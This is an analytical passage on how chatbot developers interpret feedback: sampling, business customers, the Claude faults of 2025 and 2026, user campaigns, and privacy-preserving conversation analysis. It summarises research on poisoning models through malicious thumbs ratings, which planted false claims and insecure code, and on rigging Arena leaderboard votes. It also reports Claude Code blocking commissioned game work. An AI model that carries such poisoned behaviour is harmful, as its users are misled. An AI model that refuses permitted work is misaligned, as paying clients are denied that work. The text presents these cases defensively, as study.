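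A developer should then look for the same complaint in a random sample of users. Suppose it samples 20,000 users in the week after an update and finds the complaint in the conversations of 100 of them, a rate of 0.5% with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. Comparing this with a sample from the week before the update shows how much of the complaint is new. The developer has to ask the sampled users directly about anything they wouldn't mention to the chatbot, such as the loss of a model.

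A problem can affect many people even if it doesn't appear in the sample. If none of the 20,000 users has the problem, the true rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. Among 800 million users, that could still be as many as 120,000 people. Developers can usually put off a complaint about taste that is this rare, but they need to investigate a report that the model encouraged someone to harm themselves, even if the sample contains no similar case.

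The developer should also draw separate samples by language and country. Post counts are not enough, because people in different countries use different sites, and a protest in Korean may never appear on the pages that American staff read. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant's smoother style, it acknowledged that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or overly literal in Japanese and Korean. If 5% of users wrote in those two languages and 40% of them noticed the problem, it would affect only 2% of all users and could easily be missed in a global average. If complaints about "Take a breath" came almost entirely from English speakers, the developer would have reason to change the English replies first and ask Japanese and Korean users what bothered them.

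## Reading requests from power users and business customers

A large business customer can call the developer when an update causes trouble, so it doesn't need to post on X. Many power users, heavy users who pay for or depend on advanced features, also know where engineers look for bug reports. Requests from both groups contain more detail than most angry posts, but they come from far fewer people.

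### Channels that only some customers have

A developer usually gives a large customer an account manager, who passes the customer's requests to product staff. The contract may also give the customer rights, such as notice before the developer withdraws a model.

Developers let selected customers try a model before launch, when it is still easy to change. This selection can bias the feedback even if every tester responds. Suppose 20 companies test a model with a fault that would affect 2% of all companies. If the developer chose them at random, the chance that at least one would encounter the fault is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If all 20 work in English and the fault appears only in Korean, the chance is zero.

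There is little public evidence that feedback from early-access customers has changed a model. Launch announcements often quote testers who like the product, but their praise doesn't show what they asked the developer to fix.

Developer forums are open to more people. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone with an account can report a problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software. But a useful report takes time and technical skill, so most people never write one.

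### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining product. Customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice). When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn from their exit what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but it can more easily ignore customers who have nowhere else to go. A customer therefore has the most influence when it can both complain and credibly threaten to leave.

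One business customer can outweigh many individual users. Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees, or $1.8 million a year. If an update makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the developer's expected loss is $180,000 a year. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year, so 750 subscribers would have to cancel to match that loss. The developer would also have to work out why those subscribers left, while the company can explain its reasons in one email. Free users can leave in much larger numbers without reducing subscription income, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

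A customer's threat to switch developers has to be believable. A company that already uses two developers' models can move work between them within days, but one that has built its software around a single model would have to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests, and the developer's account manager may know that.

Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives a company of its best critics. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several Claude Code power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions over its recent performance. If enough demanding programmers leave, complaints will become milder without anyone having fixed the problem.

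### Programming on ChatGPT and Claude

Business customers have the most direct contact with developers, but they are largely missing from published studies of chatbot use. The study by Chatterji and colleagues covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. It excludes team and enterprise accounts, as well as customers who use the API, which lets other software send requests to Claude.

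The gap in programming between the two chatbots, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages against 33% of work-related Claude conversations, is smaller than it looks because the figures measure different things:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage is a share of | All messages in the sample, including recipes and small talk | Conversations that might involve a work task |
| What counts | Computer programming | Programming and other computing tasks |
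| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 |

The ChatGPT figure counts messages and the Claude figure counts conversations, but this difference probably matters less because Chatterji and colleagues took only one message from each conversation they sampled.

A closer comparison uses work-related ChatGPT messages and a broader category, Technical Help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis. This category made up 18% of work-related messages in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, about two to four times ChatGPT's share. The categories still don't match exactly, and a conversation about code may come from a student or a hobbyist.

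Some of the remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between the two groups of users. Handa and colleagues got similar results when they counted accounts instead of conversations, so a few very busy programmers can't explain Claude's high figure.

Data from chat sites may now miss more programmers than before. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that Technical Help declined on ChatGPT because people had moved their programming to specialized tools. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a similar move from Claude's chat site to its API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. But Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, and Anthropic's method labels each as a separate task, so the share of coding requests in API data can overstate the share of programmers among the people affected.

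### The Claude faults of 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company at first found these reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, as the reports became more frequent, and found three separate bugs.

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could drop the most likely next word from the model's options.

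In September, Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the changes that caused the other two bugs. In one case it acted directly on user reports, reversing a change in Opus 3 after people described problems consistent with the third bug, which it had already fixed in Haiku 3.5.

Anthropic's automated tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback, so the engineers relied on users to send in examples of failures. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy.

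Large customers might not have noticed the faults. Companies can also buy Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which the second and third bugs did not affect. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If Anthropic had asked only customers of those two services, it would probably have concluded that the complaints were exaggerated.

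### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Claude Code users reported another decline in March 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, the company traced it to three changes:

| Date of change | Effect on users | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Claude Code felt less intelligent | Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium | Anthropic began restoring high effort on April 7 |
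| March 26 | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | After an hour's pause, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 |
| April 16 | Coding quality fell | A new instruction limited the length of replies | Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so their complaints didn't point to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

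Complaints had also prompted the first change. In February, users had objected that high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen and used too many tokens, the units of text that count towards usage limits. After Anthropic switched to medium, other complaints led it to switch back. Each set of complaints probably came mainly from the people the setting at the time suited least.

Most users kept medium effort even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. They may have been satisfied or may have ignored the notices. Anthropic could have learned more from an A/B test that compared how many people finished their work, how often they hit their limits and what they preferred after a few weeks.

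Internal testing can miss a fault, as it did with the length limit. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of tests found no problem. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic's own staff were also poor substitutes for customers. Many used an internal version of Claude Code, and an unrelated experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version and to introduce risky changes gradually. It credited the fixes to people who had used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. LeadDev quotes a software executive who called the postmortem constructive but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

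### Who got the higher setting back first

According to the postmortem, Anthropic reversed its decision on effort on April 7, but some customers waited longer. Medium effort had become the default in March for Opus 4.6 users on Max, a plan for individuals, and Team, a plan for businesses, according to the release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the April 7 reversal covered Team and Enterprise customers and people who used the API or a cloud service. It does not mention individual Pro and Max subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), they got high effort as the default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the week of April 20, about two weeks after businesses did.

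None of these documents explains the order. Anthropic may have put its most valuable customers first, or it may have been cautious and wanted more evidence before changing the default for individual subscribers, because high effort uses up their allowance faster.

### What experts detect and what they miss

Heavy users are more likely than others to encounter a rare fault. In August 2025, a routing fault affected 0.8% of requests. If it had occurred at random, a person who sent 5 requests would have had a 4% chance of encountering it at least once, and a person who sent 500 would have had a 98% chance. However, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault was concentrated among fewer people. It was worse for those people as a result, and others were more likely to miss it.

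Experts can also keep records that reveal a decline. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analyzed thousands of Claude Code sessions and posted the results on GitHub. She found that Claude had begun editing code without first doing the research it used to do. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she linked this to a February change that hid the model's reasoning.

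Anthropic's account supports Laurenzo's finding that quality had fallen, but does not list the February change as a cause. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that making the reasoning less visible did not change how the model worked. If he was right, Laurenzo had found a real fault but misidentified part of its cause. Her view that reasoning matters for difficult engineering has more support, since lower effort reduced reasoning and the memory bug deleted it.

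Other evidence of a decline was weaker. Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests. He saw only small differences on the tests that overlapped. Developers should check an expert's measurements as carefully as anyone else's.

Developers should treat an expert's preferences with more caution than a fault report that engineers have confirmed. A programmer working on a large system may gladly wait ten minutes for a better answer, while someone fixing a small website may want one in ten seconds. Experts are also unlikely to notice faults in tasks they never do, such as explaining a medical letter in Tagalog.

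### Buyers, employees and the people they serve

Business buyers fund the service and may know about legal or security requirements that individual users never see. But they may rarely use the system themselves, and employees who dislike it often can't choose another. In Hirschman's terms, the employer controls exit (the choice to leave), and may also control voice (the ability to complain) if only its managers talk to the developer.

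The interests of an employer and its engineers can conflict over cost. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) describes a setting that limits the effort level a user can select. If an employer set a low limit to save money, an engineer with a difficult problem could not raise it. Fortune cites a report that Anthropic had begun charging enterprise customers by usage, which would give employers more reason to set such limits. The employer might then report that the product had improved, while its engineers found it worse.

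Some people affected by a request have no part in the sale. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that the tool had started to block commissioned game work without exemptions. The programmers have a reason to complain if their clients own the games. Otherwise, the refusal may protect the original makers, whose views would not appear in Claude Code's feedback unless they also used it.

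The buyer, its staff and the public can also judge the same system from different evidence. Suppose an airline's chatbot receives 1,000 refund requests. It ends 800 of these conversations without help from staff, and the airline counts them as successes. But 300 of those 800 passengers gave up without an answer, so the chatbot dealt with only 500 requests. Staff see the 200 passengers whose requests the chatbot could not handle, and may conclude that it hardly works.

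If the developer relied on the airline's 80% success rate, it might make the chatbot less likely to transfer people, which could raise the rate and leave more passengers without refunds. To find out how many had given up, the developer would need the airline to contact a random sample of the 800.

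## Telling organised campaigns from independent opinion

When an airline complains to a developer, the developer knows who is complaining. It knows much less about who wrote 1,000 Reddit posts demanding an old model back. The posts may come from 1,000 people who each noticed a change, or from one person with 1,000 accounts.

### Four explanations for the same count

| Who sent the 1,000 posts | Different people? | Acting separately? |
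|---|---|---|
| Many annoyed users | Yes | Yes |
| A sincere organised campaign | Yes | No |
| One group posing as many | No, a few people run many accounts | No |
| Automated accounts | No, software writes or sends the posts | No |

**Brigading** is organised action by a group to make its view look more common in a feedback channel than it is. Using fake accounts is a clear example. A campaign is not brigading if its organisers openly identify themselves and ask each supporter to write once, but it is if they tell supporters to post under several names. Real protests can also be mixed, since a sincere campaign may attract a few bots.

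### Sincere campaigns

The movement to save GPT-4o is the best-documented campaign about a deployed model. #keep4o (2026), which called itself a global coalition of users and developers, issued a press release three days before the model's final removal in February 2026. It demanded renewed access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that some users wrote to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. In October, eight months after the removal, supporters filled Altman's Reddit question-and-answer session and proposed that OpenAI release the weights as an archive, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A newer petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the retirement of an older ChatGPT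 voice mode.

Such a campaign is legitimate speech, and the participants' opinions are no less real because someone asked them to write. An individual subscriber has almost no influence over OpenAI, so people without an account manager organise to be heard.

The size of a campaign depends on how many people its organisers reach, as well as how many support it. Suppose 100,000 users want a feature back, and half of those who hear about a petition sign it. An organiser who reaches 2% of these users collects 1,000 signatures, and one who reaches 40% collects 20,000. A petition also doesn't count the users who oppose the change.

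The petition for GPT-4o had more than 20,000 signatures, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). If each came from a different person, at least 20,000 people wanted the model kept, but the petition doesn't show how many others did.

GPT-4o Restoration, a site that supports the campaign to keep GPT-4o, published an analysis of posts about the model. In 36% of the posts, users gave a trusted relationship as a reason for keeping it, and in 18% they said that replacements had failed. These figures help explain why supporters cared, but they only describe people who had already joined the protest.

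### Suspected and documented fake accounts

People often suspect bots without proving it. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) repeats a claim that many messages to OpenAI staff about GPT-4o looked AI-written. Even if they were, a devoted ChatGPT user might well ask ChatGPT to write a sincere complaint. Dataconomy reports that posts praising Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also felt fake to Altman, even though he knew Codex was growing.

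No published investigation appears to have caught fake accounts trying to change how a deployed model behaves. The closest cases concern AI policy. In June 2026 OpenAI said that China-linked accounts had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centers. X later reported a farm of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about data centers, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments*. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers found the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

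Real people may hold the same opinion that fake accounts promote. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area and 40% supported them. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that the debate "existed already" and that the China-linked campaign had tried to interfere in it.

### Rigged arena votes

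Votes on comparison sites have no text to examine, so manipulation is harder to spot. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written a reply (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025).

The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. Moving a leading model by one place often took fewer than 1,000 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. However, a dishonest voter has to wait for the right model to appear, so those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts.

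In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that dishonest votes on other models can also raise a model's ranking, because the ranking formula estimates every model's strength together. In their simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when only votes on that model were dishonest. Under more realistic conditions, with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

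A newer study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. It found that dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move many models up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Arena's main text leaderboard, with more than 5 million votes, is harder to manipulate than its smaller ones for code and search. The number also varies between models and is lowest for a model just below a cluster of close rivals.

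Fleisig and colleagues also changed the rankings without using dishonest votes. When they added copies of real votes on Hungarian prompts, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th because it did well in Hungarian. If a few schools in Budapest started voting often, they could have a similar effect without meaning to. Even if Arena caught every dishonest vote, it would still have to decide how much each language should count.

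All three studies were simulations, and none altered the live rankings. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt at manipulation, but that was in early 2025.

| Defence | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, voting limits and tests that block bots | Large numbers of dishonest votes cost more | People who value anonymity may stop voting |
| Checks for unusual voting patterns | They catch careless cheats | Careful ones can escape, and some honest voters look unusual |
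| Discarding votes against a strong favorite | The gain in Min and colleagues' simulation fell from about ten places to six or seven | Honest minority tastes disappear too |
| Giving groups of prompts equal weight | No language or subject can dominate | Someone has to choose the groups |

When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already had bot protection, voting limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test. Companies can also distort the rankings by submitting copies of models. When Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by weaker models, the largest gain from this tactic fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

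### Malicious thumbs ratings

If a developer trains on thumbs ratings, one person's ratings can change what the model tells everyone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* on two small models that anyone can download. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate replies, like any other user.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which were malicious and rewarded false claims about an invented animal. Before training, the model picked the false claim on 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so on 51% to 65% of them, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

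The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, it went back to its normal answers about the animal. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Computer code was the exception, as 200 malicious ratings were enough to make the model write insecure code in 60% of tests.

Malicious ratings can influence a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. It's unclear whether this would hold among the hundreds of millions of ratings that ChatGPT receives. Commercial developers may also filter ratings before training, a safeguard the researchers could not test.

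Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing but did not test a defence. A developer could limit how many ratings from each account it uses in training. It could also train test models with and without the newest ratings, then compare the models' factual claims and code.

### Six checks on a wave of messages

A developer that receives a flood of written complaints can check them in this order:

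1. **Distinct accounts.** Count accounts instead of messages, remembering that one person can run several. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes seven posts that ChatGPT wrote from a single prompt and that six X accounts published.
2. **Concentration.** Find the share of messages from the busiest accounts. International Business Times UK's *Is Chappell Roan Victim To 'Bot-Driven Online Attack'?* covers an analysis in which 4.2% of accounts produced more than 23% of posts about the singer. Many readers took these accounts for bots, but in Lai's #Keep4o data the busiest 2.6% wrote 28%, and enthusiasm alone could explain that.
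3. **Timing.** Compare when accounts first wrote with the times of updates, news stories and campaign appeals. A sudden burst after an update is normal, because everyone meets the change at once.
4. **Near-duplicate text.** Group messages that share most of their wording. AI can reword a message endlessly, so Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined a detector of AI-written text with patterns across users, times and topics. The method found campaigns that Grimme had planted. It also found signs of coordination in real posts about the 2024 US election, where there was no answer key to check it against.
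5. **Account age.** Look for new accounts, but don't assume that old ones are genuine. CyberScoop quotes operators who aimed to build "persistent and credible accounts". A chatbot's developer can also check whether an account has ever used the model.
6. **Agreement with a random sample.** Ask randomly chosen users about the same complaint. A campaign can't flood this channel, because the developer chooses whom to ask.

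In an invented example, a chatbot with 10 million users gets a new tone, and 10,000 messages ask for the old one back.

| Check | Finding | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct accounts | 2,400 accounts sent the 10,000 messages | 2,400 |
| Concentration | 60 accounts sent 5,500 messages, but each now counts once | 2,400 |
| Timing | 1,300 accounts first wrote within three hours of a campaign's appeal | 1,100 |
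| Near-duplicate text | 650 of the rest used one of four templates | 450 |
| Account age | 50 of the rest were new and had never used the model | 400 |

Of the accounts that sent the 10,000 messages, about 400 show no sign of coordination. The other 2,000 aren't necessarily fake. If usage records show that 1,200 of the 1,300 accounts in the timing group belong to regular users, those people probably want the old tone. The developer then has at least 1,600 real users who want it back, of whom about 400 seem to have written unprompted.

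Neither number estimates opinion among all users. Suppose 2,000 randomly chosen users answer a question about the tone, and 6% want the old one back, 9% prefer the new one and the rest don't mind. If there are 10 million users, that 6% represents about 600,000 people, give or take 100,000. Far more people would want the old tone back than even the raw message count indicated, but more users would prefer the new one.

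### Honest people who look coordinated

Someone who finds it hard to write in English may copy a template or ask a chatbot for help. The Chinese version of the #keep4o press release says that Claude translated it and asks readers to pass it on. A detector of AI-written text could flag the release, and a duplicate check could flag everyone who shared it. New users can look suspicious too, especially if they arrive together because their school has just bought subscriptions. If the developer deletes these messages, it loses feedback from people who may already be underrepresented.

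When cheats are rare, even an accurate test can flag more honest people than cheats. Huang and colleagues set their test of voting patterns to flag 1% of honest voters. Suppose 500 of 100,000 voters cheat and the test catches 80% of them. It would flag 400 cheats and 995 honest voters, so 71% of the people flagged would be honest. The test also relies on honest voters having similar preferences, so it is more likely to wrongly flag people with unusual tastes. For example, it might flag someone who votes for a little-known model because it writes good Amharic.

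A developer should set suspicious messages aside instead of deleting them, and report its results with and without them. Someone who reads the messages' language should examine a sample of them. The developer can also run its checks for campaigns on a week when it has no reason to expect one, to estimate how often the checks flag genuine users.

Reports of defects don't need this filtering. An engineer can check whether a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, even if every report of the problem was automated.

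## Studying silent users through aggregate conversation analysis

Most users never rate a reply, complain in public or join a campaign, but the conversations of these **silent users** can still reveal problems. If thousands of them rephrase the same request three times, something is probably wrong. However, staff who read a random sample of chats to look for such patterns would see a great deal of private material. In the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT for health advice and 27% for mental health support. Some developers therefore use software to analyze the conversations and show staff only the results for large groups.

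### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord in Leeds, Mr Hall, won't fix the boiler. Write him a firm letter." Clio would process the conversation in six steps:

1. **Extracting attributes.** A small Claude model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Its instructions rule out names and other identifying details, so the answer might be "The user asked for a letter to a landlord about a repair."
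2. **Grouping similar conversations.** Software turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It assigns each list to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. **Describing the groups.** A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title, such as "Write letters to landlords about repairs", and a two-sentence description.
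4. **Applying minimum sizes.** Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with 500 chats cannot form a group alone.
5. **Checking privacy.** Claude scores each description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.
6. **Building a hierarchy.** Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "Housing advice" and work down to landlord letters.

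By Anthropic's estimate, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024, so even a small developer could afford a large sample.

The promise that staff don't read chats applies to research. Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety investigations that skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorized staff can link that version's results to individual accounts.

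### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the steps separately and together:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries | 96% of the summaries were accurate |
| Staff checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups | About 3% of conversations in a group did not clearly belong there |
| Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 known topics | 94% were correct, against 5% for random guessing |
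| Clio sorted a similar set on harmful or unethical topics | 84% were correct |
| An automated auditor looked for private information in a sample of 5,000 real conversations | It found some in about 10% of raw chats, 1.5% of summaries and none of the group descriptions |

The 94% figure probably overstates how well Clio works, because Claude both invented the conversations and sorted them. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that 10% of conversations on Claude's chat site cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group. If someone asks for a cheap recipe and later mentions going without food, the summary may include only the recipe.

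These tests also measured only how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic warns against citing them as evidence that Clio can judge Claude's behavior or users' emotions, which the original study did not validate. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, however trivial. Clio's prompts favor descriptions that state harms clearly, so "legal guidance" can become "uncredentialed legal advice".

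Even the size of a group is unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with a classifier that has fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable". Clio's groups can then show what each category contains.

### Differences between languages

Tamkin and colleagues compared languages in 2.3 million conversations from October and November 2024. They calculated a kind of representation ratio for each language in each group of conversations, using the whole sample as the population.

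Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than average to discuss elder care. Economic theory and anime were also more common in languages other than English. These are relative frequencies, so a topic can stand out in Japanese partly because Japanese speakers ask less about other topics, such as programming. The data give Anthropic a reason to check the quality of Claude's elder care advice in Japanese, but they don't show whether users were happy with it.

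Clio's accuracy on the invented conversations ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The gap is small, but the 15 languages tested did not include Bengali, Swahili or Indonesian, and the conversations, which Claude wrote, may contain less slang than real messages.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal information. Language models then labeled each message, using some of the earlier messages in the conversation as context. The labels came from five sets of categories, including the message's topic and whether it concerned work. The researchers saw only the labels.

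Fixed categories, unlike Clio's shifting groups, make it easy to compare one month with the next. But they can hide differences nobody thought to include. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who applied OpenAI's categories to other data, note that "Practical Guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. A developer that tracked only that category could miss a decline in medical answers.

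OpenAI checked both its satisfaction classifier and its topic labels on 149 public conversations from WildChat. The blog Thoughtful Technologist reports that people agreed only moderately with each other on topic, with a kappa of 0.46.

The researchers had stricter rules for the employment and education data they matched to about 130,000 users. They sent approved queries to a "data clean room", a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University. This minimum protects the privacy of people with unusual jobs, but it also prevents the researchers from reporting on beekeepers, for example, unless the data include at least 100 of them.

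### Who is missing from the conversations

Even a random sample of ChatGPT conversations would represent only the conversations that OpenAI allowed into the study:

| Left out | What the results may miss |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages | The needs of people who worry about privacy |
| Users who said they were under 18 | Schoolwork and problems specific to teenagers |
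| Logged-out users | People trying ChatGPT briefly or unwilling to open an account |
| Deleted conversations | Exchanges that people regretted or found embarrassing |
| Deactivated and banned accounts | Some people who quit for good, and some misuse |
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | Much of the use in offices and universities |

Clio's published results also leave out business customers. A developer should report how many users or conversations it removed at each step, so readers can judge how much coverage remains.

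### Sampling conversations or people

The sampling method also affects whose needs appear common. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 10 heavy users, who each have 45 conversations a month, and 90 light users, who each have five. Programming accounts for 80% of the heavy users' conversations and 10% of the light users'. Heavy users' conversations each contain ten replies, and light users' contain two.

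| What the developer samples | Apparent share about programming |
|---|---|
| Replies | 68% |
| Conversations | 45% |
| Users, with one random conversation from each | 17% |

For silent users, who may also be light users, the last figure is usually the most relevant.

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly for their overall ranking of tasks. To compare languages, they sampled replies and then removed duplicates from the same conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be selected. Neither method gives each person equal weight.

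Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from the 130,000 users with employment data. One represented users in proportion to how many messages they sent, and the other took up to six messages from each user. The limit greatly reduces the influence of heavy users, but someone who contributes six messages still counts three times as much as someone who contributes two. Averaging within each person first, as with thumbs ratings, would give each person equal weight.

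Sampling one conversation per person can miss occasional needs. If someone mentions feeling suicidal in one of 50 conversations, a randomly chosen conversation has a 2% chance of being that one. To estimate how many people ever have such a conversation, the developer has to run a classifier over every conversation from each sampled person.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections are rules of thumb, and they depend partly on a model following instructions. **Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what an analyst publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a Google system that meets this standard for chats. For any possible result:

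probability with a conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible. If the published report would have a 2% chance of mentioning kidney infections without your conversation, including your conversation could raise that chance to at most 3.3%. A reader of the report therefore learns very little about whether you discussed a kidney infection.

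A fixed minimum size doesn't give this guarantee. If the minimum is 50 and someone already knows about 49 conversations in a group, they can tell from the group's appearance that at least one more exists. Urania adds random noise to the size before checking it against the minimum, so a group might appear with 48 conversations or be left out with 52.

Urania also adds noise when it locates the group centers. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, which has about 200 keywords in some versions. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's description using only the most common keywords. That model is not given any conversations, so it has no private details to leak.

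This method loses detail. The landlord letters might become a group about "housing, writing and repairs". If Tamil speakers complained that the chatbot addressed them too familiarly, the description could mention the problem only if the keyword list had suitable terms. Noise also matters more for small groups. With an ε of 0.5 for group sizes, the typical error is about three conversations, which is trivial for a group of 10,000 but can determine whether a group of 50 appears.

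Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, not everything a person has written. With an ε of 0.1, adding one conversation can multiply the probability of a given output by at most about 1.1. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no real protection. Sampling one conversation per user would solve this and also count every user equally.

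Google has since used the method on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to make or edit images. The paper also reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to less private ones. That is encouraging, but a general summary can read well and still omit the complaint a developer needs to know about.

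*SHIP* (2026) addresses another weakness of earlier methods, which mostly counted each attribute separately. They could show how many conversations were in Tamil and how many were about medicine, but not how many were in Tamil and about medicine. A developer looking for a problem that affects one language needs this combined count.

### Attacks and audits

*CanaryBench* (2026) tests ordinary safeguards by planting secret strings in 60% of 3,000 invented conversations. A minimum group size of 25 and automatic removal of identifying text together kept every string out of the summaries. But the test checked only for exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase that revealed a secret.

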